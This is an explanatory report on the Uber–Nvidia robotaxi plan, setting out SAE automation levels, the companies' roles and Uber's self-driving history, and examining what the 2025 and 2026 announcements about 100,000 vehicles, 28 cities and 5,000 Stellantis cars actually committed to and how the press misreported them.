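# The Uber–Nvidia robotaxi plan, October 2025 to March 2026

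## What is a robotaxi, and what do Uber and Nvidia each bring?

A robotaxi is a self-driving car that carries paying passengers. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving team, leads the business in the United States. It operates roughly 4,000 vehicles across more than a dozen metropolitan areas, according to *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). Uber, the ride-hailing company, and Nvidia, best known for the chips that train and run AI models, plan a robotaxi service of their own. They aim to launch it in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027 and to reach 28 cities by 2028. Uber would bring the riders and look after the fleet, Nvidia would provide the computers and software that do the driving, and carmakers would supply the vehicles.

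### Levels of automation

The usual terms for automated driving come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from an association of engineers that defines six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. A Level 1 system either steers or controls the speed, and a Level 2 system does both, but in each case the person must keep watching the road and deal with whatever the system misses. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is switched on. A Level 3 system may still need a person to take over, so someone has to stay ready. A Level 4 system doesn't need anyone on standby, but it works only in the places and conditions it was designed for. A Level 5 system could drive anywhere a typically skilled human driver could.

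SAE International defines Level 4 using three terms. The "dynamic driving task" is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, and noticing and responding to what is on the road, but not choosing the destination or route. The "operational design domain" is the set of limits within which the system works, such as particular streets, speeds, weather or hours of the day. "Fallback" is the response when something breaks or the car is about to leave those limits. A Level 4 system performs the whole driving task and the fallback, on a sustained basis, within its operational design domain. In a fallback, it might pull on to the shoulder, switch on the hazard lights, cut the motor and summon roadside help, and the passenger can sleep throughout. If a system relies even occasionally on a remote human to perform the fallback, SAE counts it as Level 3.

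The Level 4 label by itself is little indication of how hard the driving is. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have met the definition for decades because their operational design domain is far simpler than a city full of cyclists and roadworks. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it is designing the system to do, because SAE International holds that no complete set of tests can establish a system's level. A prototype with a test driver behind the wheel therefore still counts as Level 4 if its maker is designing it for that level, and a company can correctly describe its software as Level 4 years before anyone rides in a car without a driver.

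"Level 4-ready" is a weaker description than "Level 4" and is not one of the six levels. A Level 4-ready car has the computers, sensors and backup systems that Level 4 needs, but nobody has yet shown that it can drive without a human or permitted it to do so. Nvidia uses the phrase for cars built on DRIVE Hyperion, its reference design for the computers and sensors that carmakers build into their vehicles. The Robot Report's *NVIDIA partners with Uber to deploy AVs starting in 2027* (2025) reports Nvidia's claim that the October 2025 version, Hyperion 10, makes any vehicle Level 4-ready. That claim can only concern equipment, because the car still needs software that drives well enough, evidence that it does, and a regulator's consent.

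A car described as Level 4-ready may not yet be in service as a robotaxi, as the new Mercedes-Benz S-Class shows. In *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Nvidia's announcement of January 2026, Soares described a Level 4-ready version that Uber's customers would be able to hail. It would run DRIVE AV, Nvidia's driving software, on Hyperion hardware. Soares wrote of "future robotaxi operations" but gave no date. A separate S-Class project, with driving software from the Chinese company Momenta, was not yet in service either. Mercedes-Benz expected to put its first test vehicles on the roads of Abu Dhabi later in 2026. Waymo, by contrast, already has Level 4 cars in service, carrying the public with nobody at the wheel.

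A car that runs Nvidia's DRIVE AV software is not necessarily a robotaxi either. Nvidia also sells the software for ordinary customers' cars, and in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, Nvidia presents it as an enhanced Level 2 system, which a driver has to supervise all the time.

### Four roles in a robotaxi service

With a conventional taxi, one person can own the car, drive it, clean it and find the customers. A robotaxi service splits this work into four roles, and a company may fill one or more of them. The table compares the Uber–Nvidia plan with a programme that is further along, in which Uber works with the electric carmaker Lucid and the driving-software developer Nuro.

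| Role | What it involves | Uber–Nvidia plan | Lucid–Nuro programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmaker | Designs and builds the vehicle, including steering and brakes that a computer can operate | Several, including Stellantis and Mercedes-Benz | Lucid |
| Driving-software developer | Writes and tests the system that drives | Nvidia, with DRIVE AV | Nuro |
| Fleet operator | Keeps the cars charged, clean, repaired and fit for service, and helps them from a distance | Uber | Uber or its partners |
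| Ride-hailing platform | Takes bookings and payments and matches riders with cars | Uber | Uber |

Fleet operation is the least familiar of the four to Uber, whose human drivers look after their own cars. In its October 2025 release, Uber said it would oversee remote assistance, charging, cleaning, maintenance and customer support. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises a car when its driving system cannot determine how to proceed. The assistant does not drive the car and, in a Level 4 service, cannot be the backup when the system fails. Someone must also check each car before it goes out and switch on its driving system, a job SAE International assigns to a "dispatcher".

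When Uber and Nvidia published their timetable in March 2026, they did not say who would buy the cars, and they referred to the carmakers only as a growing roster of partners. This is a large omission because a fleet's owner, who may not be its operator, bears the cost when vehicles lose value or stand idle.

The table's software column is a simplification. The March plan is for cars that run entirely on Nvidia's software. In October 2025, Stellantis, the carmaker behind Jeep, Peugeot and Fiat, also planned to build Nvidia's full set of driving technology into its vehicles. But later in 2026, Nvidia's *Physical AI Takes the Wheel*, a survey of the company's robotaxi customers, listed Stellantis and Uber together with Wayve, a British developer of driving software that competes with DRIVE AV. The survey listed Nvidia's part in that project as Hyperion and computing.

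### Why Uber relies on partners

Uber once tried to build its own self-driving system. Its Advanced Technologies Group put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco in December 2016 without the permits California required, and the state's motor vehicle department ordered them off the road about a week later. Waymo sued Uber over trade secrets. Uber continued testing in Arizona, where one of its modified Volvos killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe on the night of 18 March 2018.

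The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it not to brake hard in an emergency to soften a collision, leaving that to the human operator in the driver's seat. The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, with the car travelling at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency, and traced all of these to an "inadequate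 safety culture". The finding still bears on Uber's plans because service in each new city is to start with a human operator, who makes the car safer only if the company can keep that person attentive through long uneventful stretches.

Uber gave up its self-driving division because of its cost as well as the crash. The division was spending roughly $500 million a year and was on course to run out of funds by the end of 2021, according to *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020), and investors, including SoftBank, had spent months urging Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, to reconsider it. In December 2020 Uber agreed to transfer the division and its roughly 1,200 employees to Aurora, a self-driving start-up half the division's size. Uber received no cash. It invested $400 million in Aurora, and Khosrowshahi joined Aurora's board (Aurora, 2020). Uber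 received a 26% stake in Aurora and a guarantee that Aurora's self-driving vehicles would launch on Uber's network. The guarantee did not bring robotaxis soon, because Aurora chose to start with lorries.

Since then, Uber has signed agreements with nearly every major robotaxi company except Tesla, according to *Uber will operate its own robotaxis again* (Mathews, 2026). In the earlier agreements, the partner owned and ran the cars while Uber supplied the customers. Khosrowshahi spoke in the March 2026 release of an "increasingly multi-player AV world" (AV stands for autonomous vehicle). Uber is in a strong position if many companies can make a car drive itself, because each of them needs riders and Uber's app already has them, but if only one or two can, they can do without the app.

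There are signs of the second outcome. Waymo offers its cars through Uber in Austin and Atlanta, but Maxwell reports that Waymo has confirmed plans to end the arrangement and launch its own app in both cities in January 2028. Nvidia is a safer partner in this respect because it has no ride-hailing app of its own. But the partnership isn't exclusive, and Lyft, Uber's main American rival, also plans to use Hyperion.

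Uber has also begun to put its own money into vehicles. The Lucid–Nuro programme has grown to at least 35,000 planned cars, and Uber has invested $500 million in Lucid. In March 2026 it agreed to buy 10,000 robotaxis from Rivian, another maker of electric cars, if Rivian meets its development milestones, with an option to go up to 50,000. Mathews calls this a reversal for a company whose chief executive had long insisted that it was a marketplace and owned no cars. Uber has still kept to the core of the 2020 decision. It builds neither the vehicles nor the software that drives them, so when a robotaxi can appear in its app depends on other companies' engineering.

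Uber can offer an engineering partner driving data as well as customers and depots. Bloomberg's *Uber Eyes 100,000 Nvidia-Based Robotaxis Starting in 2027* (2025) mentions a January 2025 agreement under which Uber provides some of its driving data to improve Nvidia's models.

### Why a chipmaker supplies the driving system

Nvidia's car business brought in only about 1% of its revenue in the latest quarter it had reported by October 2025, but sales were growing faster there than in the company's other lines, according to Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2025). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said "It's going to be a very large market" when he presented Hyperion 10.

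Nvidia can sell robotaxi developers more than the in-car chip. It says a robotaxi programme needs three kinds of computer: one in the data centre to train the driving models, one to test them in simulated traffic, and one in the vehicle. A developer may therefore be a customer without buying Nvidia's in-car chip. Tesla, for example, trains its driving networks on Nvidia machines. Demand for these other computers also helps explain why Nvidia gives some of its software away. Alpamayo is its family of open driving models, which produce a path for the car and a written chain of reasoning. Developers can adapt these models to their own cars, and the more of them do so, the more computing they need. Cosmos is Nvidia's collection of models and tools for searching, generating and simulating video of the physical world.

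Offering a complete system also lets Nvidia reach carmakers that have no driving software of their own. Waymo and Nuro spent years and very large sums developing theirs. A carmaker that uses Hyperion and DRIVE AV together can, in principle, skip most of that work, and Nvidia can spread the cost of one driving system over many brands. Nvidia has not yet shown through a driverless service that one system transfers easily between different vehicles.

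The March 2026 agreement puts Nvidia in more direct competition with some of its customers. The joint release described it as "NVIDIA's evolution into a full-stack L4 software provider", where "full-stack" means everything from reading the sensors to moving the wheel. Nuro, Wayve and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, all use Nvidia's computers and write driving software that competes with DRIVE AV. Nvidia still serves them, and Hyperion can run any compatible driving software. On the same day as the Uber timetable, Nvidia (2026) announced that Nissan's Level 4 cars will use Hyperion with Wayve's software.

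An "Nvidia-powered" robotaxi may thus use Nvidia's driving software or only its computers. The whole fleet for the 28 cities is to run on Nvidia's DRIVE AV software. The 100,000 vehicles that Nvidia mentioned in October 2025 may not all use it, since Nvidia expected to develop them with Uber's other partners as well.

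## What did the companies promise in October 2025 and March 2026?

Nvidia and Uber announced their plan in two parts, both during GTC, Nvidia's product conference. On 28 October 2025, Nvidia gave a target of 100,000 vehicles but no date for reaching it. On 16 March 2026, the two companies gave dates and a target of 28 cities, without saying how many vehicles there would be. The table compares the main terms.

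| | 28 October 2025 | 16 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of vehicles | 100,000 | No figure |
| Start date | 2027 | First half of 2027 |
| End date | None ("over time") | "By 2028" |
| Places | Worldwide, with no list of cities | Los Angeles and San Francisco first, then 28 cities on four continents |
| Driving software | Nvidia's or another developer's | Nvidia's DRIVE AV only |
| Kinds of vehicle | Robotaxis and probably delivery vehicles | Robotaxis |
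| Stated conditions | Nvidia "can support" the expansion | Three stages in each city; Nvidia's products "when-and-if-available" |

### The 100,000 vehicles

Nvidia said it "can support Uber" in expanding a worldwide autonomous fleet to "100,000 vehicles over time, starting in 2027", according to GamesBeat's *Robotaxis go mainstream*. Nvidia was describing what it could supply and did not say how much of it Uber would use. It gave 2027 as the start of the expansion but set no deadline for completing it. Its statement would still hold if Uber added a few hundred cars in 2027 and took until the late 2030s to reach 100,000.

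Uber was more cautious. In its own release that day, it mentioned at least 5,000 vehicles from Stellantis but not the 100,000 figure. A week later, on Uber's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), an analyst asked Khosrowshahi when the 100,000 vehicles would arrive and who would own them. He neither repeated nor disputed the number and gave no date. He mentioned a period of years only once, referring to ten years when he described a future in which every new car is Level 4-ready and owners can offer theirs to a service such as Uber. He called the Stellantis vehicles "initial" and said he expected their number to grow significantly.

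Bloomberg wrote that Uber aimed to have a fleet of 100,000 "eventually", which is a fair summary only if it includes that word, because the companies gave no timeline for reaching their target. Gizmodo's *Nvidia and Uber Say They're Building a 100,000-Vehicle Robotaxi Network* also pointed out the missing timeline. It reported that Waymo, the market leader, had roughly 2,000 robotaxis at the time, so the fleet Nvidia described would be about fifty times as large.

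The total of 100,000 probably includes delivery vehicles. Nvidia gave the figure for Uber's autonomous fleet as a whole, and the planned network combines Uber's robotaxis with its autonomous delivery fleets, according to The Robot Report. Oninvest's *Uber has agreed with Nvidia to create a fleet of 100,000 robotaxis* also quotes Uber on developing "robotaxis and self-driving delivery vehicles". But Kari Briski, a vice president at Nvidia, spoke in a press briefing only of "a worldwide fleet of Uber robotaxis". Without a breakdown from Nvidia, nobody outside the companies can tell how many of the vehicles would carry passengers.

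The total could also include cars that run other companies' driving software. Briski said that the vehicles would use Nvidia Drive, a brand that covers in-car computers as well as software. Uber's release named ten developers, including Aurora and WeRide. Nvidia included the Lucid–Nuro programme in its later survey of robotaxi customers because the cars use DRIVE AGX Thor, the computer in Hyperion 10. If Nvidia counts that programme's 35,000 or more cars, over a third of the 100,000 would not use Nvidia's driving software. Nvidia has not said whether it counts them. The total is therefore a better guide to how many in-car computers Nvidia hopes to sell than to how many cars will use its driving software.

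Huang's remarks that day fit this broad reading. He said Nvidia and Uber were creating "a framework for the entire industry to deploy autonomous fleets at scale", according to AFP's *Uber partners with Nvidia to deploy 100,000 robotaxis* (2025). On stage he called Hyperion "a new computing platform for us" and said carmakers could use it for commercial and passenger vehicles as well as dedicated robotaxis. Uber's shares rose nearly 1.5% and then fell back. Nvidia's rose nearly 6% to a record, though it had other news at the conference.

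### Reports of 100,000 vehicles by 2027

Some reports shortened Nvidia's sentence and dropped its qualifications. AFP described an alliance to deploy 100,000 robotaxis "starting in 2027", without "can support" or "over time". TTNews' *Uber to Deploy 100,000 Nvidia-Powered Robotaxis*, a version of Bloomberg's story, says Uber will begin expanding "a fleet of 100,000 autonomous vehicles" in 2027, as though 100,000 were the starting point. Careful readers could still work out what both reports meant, but anyone skimming them would probably expect all 100,000 vehicles in 2027.

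Other outlets stated that mistake as fact. Storyboard18 reported that Uber planned to introduce 100,000 autonomous vehicles by 2027. Kumaresan's *Nvidia, Uber Partner To Roll Out 100,000 Robotaxis Starting 2027* has the correct timing in its headline, but the summary below it wrongly gives the target as 100,000 robotaxis "by 2027".

S&P Global Mobility (2026), a research firm that covers the car industry, also made this error in April 2026, when it wrote that Uber intended to have 100,000 autonomous vehicles by 2027. That is hard to reconcile with the firm's forecast, in the same article, that annual sales of Level 4 vehicles for mobility services would rise from fewer than 10,000 in 2025 to roughly 500,000 by 2035. If sales grew by the same percentage every year, the total for 2025 through 2027 would be under 50,000, less than half of what Uber alone would need.

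CleanTechnica's *Uber, NVIDIA, & Stellantis Team Up On Robotaxis & AI* (2025) made the opposite mistake, giving the partners' goal as 5,000 self-driving vehicles with no timeframe. Uber's release included the Stellantis number but not Nvidia's, so anyone who read only that release could have reached the same conclusion.

### The 28 cities

In March, Uber and Nvidia said in a joint release that they "plan to launch" a fleet that runs entirely on Nvidia's software. The headline was firmer, with Nvidia "to Launch" the robotaxis, and Reuters' *Uber, Nvidia plan robotaxi rollout in 28 cities starting next year* (2026) reported that the companies "will deploy" them. Nvidia also mentioned the plan in its own release about Hyperion.

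The March promise is more specific than October's. Both companies made it, they named the first two cities, and the first date was at most fifteen months away. It also depends on a single developer's software, so Uber can't fulfil it by adding cars from Nuro or Wayve. But the companies gave no fleet size, service area, opening hours or number of trips, so a handful of cars in each of the 28 cities would literally fulfil the promise.

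The end date is also ambiguous, because "by 2028" can mean before 2028 begins or before it ends. If the first two cities open between January and June 2027, the companies would have six to twelve months to add the other 26 before 1 January 2028, a rate of about two to four cities a month. If they have until 31 December 2028, they would have eighteen to twenty-four months and could add a little over one a month. On Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, Khosrowshahi again said "by 2028" without explaining which he meant. He also said he expected to be in Los Angeles and San Francisco "in 2027", leaving out "the first half". He was listing milestones from memory, so this may just be shorthand, but it would allow a launch six months later than the March release did.

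It is also unclear what counts as being in a city. The joint release describes three stages for each city, the second of which is service with a human operator, and sets a goal of 28 cities "with driverless operations" by 2028. Nvidia's own release mentions only launching a fleet across 28 cities. In August, Khosrowshahi said that Uber tracks the number of cities where it is live "both with vehicle operators and then without vehicle operators". By that count, a city is live even if every car has an operator. For the first half of 2027, the companies promised only a launch, and the order of the stages suggests that the first passengers would ride with an operator.

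The summary at the top of Nvidia's release has "28 markets", while the body has "28 cities and four continents". The "markets" are almost certainly cities, because "cities" also appears in the joint release and Khosrowshahi uses the two words interchangeably when he talks about robotaxis. On the August call, he gave the same year-end target first as 15 cities and then as 15 markets. In business writing, though, a market is often a whole country. In Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), for example, the company expected a takeover to extend its reach to "nearly 100 markets", which can't mean cities because Uber was opening in more than 100 new cities as part of its ordinary growth. S&P Global Mobility also distinguishes the two, describing Uber's target for 2026 as more than 10 markets across at least 15 cities.

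The joint release lists San Francisco as one of the first two locations, while Nvidia's lists the San Francisco Bay Area, which includes San Jose and Oakland. A service that ran only in San Jose would fit Nvidia's description but not the joint one.

The companies did not name the other 26 cities in March. They said only that the 28 would be in North America, Europe, Australia and Asia. Khosrowshahi repeated the total in August without naming any more cities, and Nvidia's later survey does not list them either.

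Uber's other robotaxi announcements don't show which other cities the plan covers, because most of the cities in them are for programmes that use different software. The London and Tokyo programmes use Wayve's, for example, and the Zagreb programme uses software from the Chinese developer Pony.ai. Uber also expects robotaxis from Zoox in Los Angeles by mid-2027 and from Lucid and Nuro in the Bay Area, so even in these two cities, which the companies did name, the arrival of self-driving cars in Uber's app would not show that Nvidia had kept its promise.

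Whether Munich counts towards the 28 cities depends on whether Nvidia's software must drive the cars. In June 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that Uber would launch a robotaxi programme there later in the year with Hyperion hardware and driving software from another developer, Autobrains. Munich would not count under the March terms, because the cars would not use Nvidia's driving software. But it could count under the broader description in Nvidia's later survey, where the company wrote that Uber was expanding a fleet of DRIVE Hyperion vehicles and planned to reach 28 cities by 2028. Nvidia then listed fourteen companies that were helping to bring Nvidia-powered robotaxis to Uber, ten of which develop their own driving software.

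Nvidia did not announce a change of plan, and the survey may just be less precise than the March releases. But the survey's looser version of the target would be much easier to meet, since any developer on the list could contribute. Meeting it would also be weak evidence that DRIVE AV can run a driverless service, which was the new part of the March announcement.

Neither chief executive mentioned a date or a number of cities in his quote for the joint release. Khosrowshahi said the partnership would help bring robotaxis "to more riders over time". Huang said the "ChatGPT moment" had arrived for physical AI, which controls machines such as cars and robots. He also said he was "delighted to connect NVIDIA's large ecosystem of robotaxi-ready partners to the Uber network", which fits the broad October plan better than a fleet with only Nvidia's software.

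### Why the two numbers do not belong together

The companies never promised 100,000 robotaxis in 28 cities by 2028, although their announcements seem to when read together. The figure of 100,000 comes from the October announcement. It was not a commitment, and neither March release mentions it. *Uber Plans Nvidia-Powered Robotaxis in LA and SF by 2027* comes close to combining the two claims, because it calls the 100,000 vehicles "an earlier commitment" just before it discusses the 28 cities.

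The two numbers also measure different things. The 100,000 may include delivery vehicles and cars that run other developers' software, while the 28 cities are for robotaxis that Nvidia's software drives. Nvidia could therefore reach 28 cities with a few thousand cars and still be decades from 100,000, or Uber could have 100,000 vehicles with Nvidia computers but DRIVE AV driving in only a few cities.

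The combined version would mean about 3,600 vehicles per city if the 100,000 were spread evenly across all 28. Waymo has roughly 4,000 in all of its metropolitan areas, so in every city Uber and Nvidia would have to build a fleet nearly as large as Waymo's total, within two years of their first launch.

In August 2026, Uber said in its prepared remarks that its partners had committed approximately 120,000 vehicles to its network "over the coming years", and that it expected to commit more than $10 billion of its own capital. Separately, it said that autonomous vehicles were live on its app in seven cities and that it was on track for "as many as 15" by the end of the year. TechSpot's *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities* (2026) again combined separate statements into one plan, and changed "as many as 15" to "at least 15".

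The 120,000 figure covers vehicles from all of Uber's partners, so it is not an update of Nvidia's 100,000. Uber did not say how many of the vehicles would use Nvidia's computers or its driving software. Adding the two totals would probably count some vehicles twice, because the Lucid–Nuro cars could belong to both.

### Disclaimers and financial terms

Nvidia's March release ends with a legal notice, part of which identifies the company's expectations, including those about its partners, as forward-looking statements under US securities law. The law gives companies some protection from investors' lawsuits over forecasts that prove wrong, if they label the forecasts and warn of the risks. The risks Nvidia lists include design faults, changes in regulation and its dependence on other manufacturers.

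In the rest of the notice, Nvidia tells readers not to take its statements as "a commitment, promise, or legal obligation". It will offer many of the products on a "when-and-if-available basis", can change their timing at its "sole discretion", and accepts no liability if they are late or never appear. The products in the release include Hyperion and DRIVE AV, without which Uber could not launch an Nvidia-driven fleet.

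Nvidia attached the same notice to its June announcement about Munich and other Hyperion projects, and large American companies routinely publish something similar, so it is not a sign that Nvidia had particular doubts about Uber. But because of the notice, nobody outside the partnership can treat the 28 cities as an obligation. The joint release has no such notice, though Uber's head of investor relations told listeners at the start of both the November and August calls not to place "undue reliance" on forward-looking statements. The companies may have a private contract with firmer terms, such as minimum orders or penalties for delay, but they did not disclose one in March.

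They disclosed no financial terms then either. The joint release gives no price for the cars or the software, mentions no order, and doesn't explain how Uber and Nvidia would share the fares. In November, Khosrowshahi had partly explained who would own the cars. He said Uber could "lean in with our balance sheet early on", meaning that it might put its own money into the first fleets to show that they can earn a return. He expected outside investors to own the cars later and collect an income from them, much as property trusts own hotels that other companies run. By August 2026, Uber was looking for such investors, but it did not say how much of its $10 billion would go towards cars with Nvidia's software.

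Uber can disclose much more when it has placed an order, as its agreement with Rivian from the same month shows. S&P Global Mobility puts the initial deal, for Rivian's R2 model, at $300 million and says Uber's investment could rise to as much as $1.25 billion by 2031 if Rivian meets its self-driving targets. For the Nvidia fleet, the companies have published only the name of the software, two cities and a timetable.

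## How firm is the promise of 5,000 Stellantis vehicles?

By December 2026, nobody had announced an order for the 5,000 vehicles that Uber expects from Stellantis. The number dates from 28 October 2025, when Stellantis, Uber, Nvidia and the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced an expressly non-binding memorandum of understanding.

### What Uber and Stellantis said

Uber's wording was firmer than Stellantis's. Uber said that Stellantis "will be among the first" carmakers to deliver "at least 5,000" Nvidia-powered robotaxis for Uber's operations in the United States and abroad. In its release that day, Stellantis (2025) announced a collaboration "to explore the joint development and future deployment" of Level 4 vehicles. It mentioned the number as part of Uber's plan to deploy Stellantis vehicles in selected cities, "starting with 5,000 units".

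Uber said Stellantis would deliver the 5,000 vehicles, and Stellantis said Uber would deploy them. Stellantis did not say it had agreed to build that many, and Uber did not say it had agreed to buy them.

The memorandum leaves technology development, licensing, production and vehicle procurement to later agreements. Those agreements would contain nearly all the terms needed to make the 5,000-vehicle figure enforceable. A development agreement would normally settle who adapts the vehicles to Nvidia's system and who pays for the work. A licence would set the price and terms for using DRIVE AV. A production agreement would fix the factory, the volume and the dates, and a purchase contract would name the buyer, the price and what each side owes if it pulls out.

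These contracts also depend on one another. Stellantis has little reason to equip a production line before somebody orders vehicles, and a buyer has little reason to order thousands before Nvidia has shown that its software can operate them without a human driver.

Uber had made a stronger commitment to Lucid and Nuro. According to TTNews, it committed in July 2025 to buy and operate 20,000 of their vehicles over six years, together with other partners. TTNews counts those vehicles towards Nvidia's total of 100,000. The 5,000 Stellantis vehicles would make up 5% of that total.

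### Who would do what

Stellantis would design, engineer and manufacture the vehicles and build in Nvidia's DRIVE AV software, which has Level 4 functions for both driving and parking. Nvidia would provide the software and the Hyperion 10 design it runs on. Uber would operate the robotaxi service.

Foxconn, best known for assembling iPhones, would work with Stellantis on hardware and on systems integration, which means getting computers, sensors and wiring from different suppliers to work together in one vehicle. Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, described the company's contribution as high-performance computing and sensor integration.

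The memorandum is not binding, so Stellantis's list of these roles is better read as how the companies would divide the work if they went ahead. Stellantis used "will" throughout the list, which could make the project seem settled to someone who read nothing else. It named Uber as the operator but did not say who would own the vehicles.

### The van and the small car

The plan uses two Stellantis platforms, K0 and STLA Small. A platform is a set of parts that a carmaker shares among several models, such as the floor, suspension and electrical system. The K0 is a medium-sized van, which Stellantis sells in Europe as the Peugeot Expert and Citroën Dispatch, among other names. STLA Small is for small cars. A van has room for groups, luggage or parcels, while a small car is enough for the one or two people on a typical taxi ride. Stellantis says it designed the platforms for both passenger and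 commercial use, but it has not said how many of the 5,000 vehicles would be vans.

Stellantis calls both platforms "AV-Ready" and says they can support Level 4 driving through upgrades in backup systems, sensors and high-performance computing. The backups matter because a Level 4 car has to stop safely on its own when something breaks. If the power steering fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still turn the wheel, with more effort. With nobody in the driver's seat, a second steering system has to take over, and it needs its own power supply in case the first supply is what failed.

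Mercedes-Benz's new S-Class has backup systems for steering, braking, computing and power, according to Automotive Fleet. Stellantis's release does not list the parts it would duplicate, but a Stellantis van would probably need much the same. Fitting these systems into a cheaper vehicle without losing the price advantage is a large part of the engineering job. Stellantis says it has optimised the platforms for total cost of ownership, meaning the purchase price plus the cost of running the vehicle over its life, but it gave no figure for either.

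By June 2026 Stellantis was using the name "L4-Ready Platforms" and planned to show a robotaxi built on one at a London trade fair that month, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Stellantis showcases 5G satellite connectivity and L4-Ready Platform at MOVE 2026*. The name, like "Level 4-ready", describes only the vehicle's equipment.

### Production in 2028, launch in 2027

Stellantis aims to start production in 2028. Uber and Nvidia plan to launch in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027, six months to two years earlier. Series-built Stellantis vehicles therefore can't supply the California launch on the published schedule.

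The Stellantis vehicles could contribute little to the 28 cities either. If the deadline is the start of 2028, none will be ready, and if it is the end of that year, only a few may be, because factories usually increase output gradually. Stellantis gave no date for completing the 5,000.

Stellantis expected pilot programmes and testing to "ramp up over the coming years", and it said that Uber's operations with its vehicles would begin in the United States. TTNews combined the two statements in its summary, saying that the pilots would begin in the United States before 2028. That is plausible, but Stellantis did not say where the pilots would be. The companies promised no minimum number of cars, so a few prototypes, converted vans with human operators, could in principle carry the first passengers in Los Angeles, though nobody has said that this is the plan.

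### Which cars will open the California service?

By December 2026, no company had announced which vehicles would be used for the 2027 launch. In their joint release, Uber and Nvidia say only that Nvidia will introduce its software with "leading OEMs" (carmakers). The plural suggests more than one make.

The Mercedes-Benz S-Class is the best candidate among the cars the companies have publicly described. It is due to run DRIVE AV and be available through Uber. Bloomberg's *Nvidia, Mercedes-Benz Move Forward With Planned Robotaxis* (2026) describes plans for services in "major global cities", and Automotive Fleet lists North America among the regions where Mercedes-Benz intends to deploy Level 4 cars.

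The companies did not give a launch date for the S-Class service, as CBT News pointed out, and they have not linked it to Los Angeles or San Francisco. A large fleet of S-Classes would also be expensive. Mercedes-Benz (2026) presents the project as a luxury service, which Uber and another ride-hailing company, Lumo, plan to offer. Uber could use the S-Class to start a small premium service in two cities, but it would almost certainly want a cheaper vehicle for the other 26.

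Other carmakers fit the description less well. When it announced the 28-city plan, Nvidia (2026) said BYD, Geely, Isuzu and Nissan were building Level 4-ready vehicles on Hyperion, but it did not say in its summary that any of them would supply Uber's first two cities. Isuzu mainly makes lorries and buses, and the Level 4 cars that Nissan has announced use Wayve's software.

The robotaxis that Uber is already testing in the Bay Area run on Nuro's driving software, so they don't meet the Nvidia launch's requirement for DRIVE AV. Uber and Lucid began tests there with nobody at the wheel in November 2026, and Moon (2026), in *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*, described the cars as almost ready for the public. With the Nvidia launch window due to open in January 2027, Uber had yet to name a vehicle for it.

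### Stellantis's later agreements

Stellantis has since made robotaxi plans with other software developers and with one of Uber's competitors. The table sets them beside the 2025 memorandum.

| Announced | Ride-hailing company | Driving software | Nvidia's part | Number of vehicles | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Uber | Nvidia's DRIVE AV | Software and Hyperion 10 | 5,000 to start with | Production from 2028 |
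| 17 June 2026 | Uber | Wayve's AI Driver | None mentioned | None given | None given |
| 23 October 2026, France | Uber, according to one report | Wayve's AI Driver | Hyperion | None given | None given |
| 23 October 2026, Greater Paris | Bolt | Possibly Pony.ai's | Hyperion | None given | Pilot from 2028 |

The June agreement is the closest to the original. Stellantis (2026) announced that it would "jointly explore" Level 4 robotaxis with Wayve and Uber under another non-binding memorandum. The clause on what remains to be agreed is the same as in 2025, and so is the sentence that leaves each company free to work with others. Stellantis would again build the vehicles and Uber would put them on its network, but Wayve would replace Nvidia as the software developer. Neither Nvidia nor Foxconn appears in the release.

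Stellantis also warned in June that there could be "no assurance" that the transactions would be completed or would keep to the expected scope or timing. The plan sounded much firmer two weeks later, when Shirouzu reported for Reuters, in *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans*, that Wayve had said it "will deploy" its system in Stellantis robotaxis on Uber's network.

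Wayve was already working with both Stellantis and Uber. Under an agreement from May 2026, Stellantis plans to put Wayve's software into cars for private buyers from 2028, starting in North America, with the driver supervising. In October, Wayve and Stellantis showed a Fiat 500e and a Maserati Grecale driving hands-free in Turin, according to *Wayve, Stellantis and Nvidia team up with France on self-driving cars* (Popa, 2026). Some of that work should carry over to robotaxis, because in both cases Wayve has to connect its software to a Stellantis vehicle's controls. Wayve and Uber have also offered rides in London since September, with a safety driver in every car.

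The French initiative brought Nvidia back as a hardware supplier. On 23 October 2026, Wayve, Stellantis and Nvidia said they would work with the French government to introduce self-driving vehicles in France and speed up their rollout across the European Union. Wayve's software would run on Hyperion in Stellantis's L4-Ready vehicles, together with Halos OS, Nvidia's safety operating system.

Uber's role in France is less certain. Kapela (2026), in *Stellantis, Wayve, Nvidia et Uber s'allient pour déployer des véhicules autonomes*, names Uber as a full partner that would contribute its network. But Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Stellantis*, a news agency's summary of the companies' statement, does not mention Uber. Popa relies on Kapela's magazine for the claim that Uber is involved.

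The French plan is no more definite than the memoranda. The partners named no cities, and local transport companies are to consult unions and city authorities before any service begins. Popa adds that the only EU approval route for fully self-driving cars is limited to 1,500 vehicles a year. At that rate, approving 5,000 would take more than three years. The business case was also still open. Kapela reports that Anne-Laure Vincke, Stellantis's head of innovation, said at the Paris conference where the partners announced the project that expansion had to be profitable for the carmaker, the technology supplier and the service operator.

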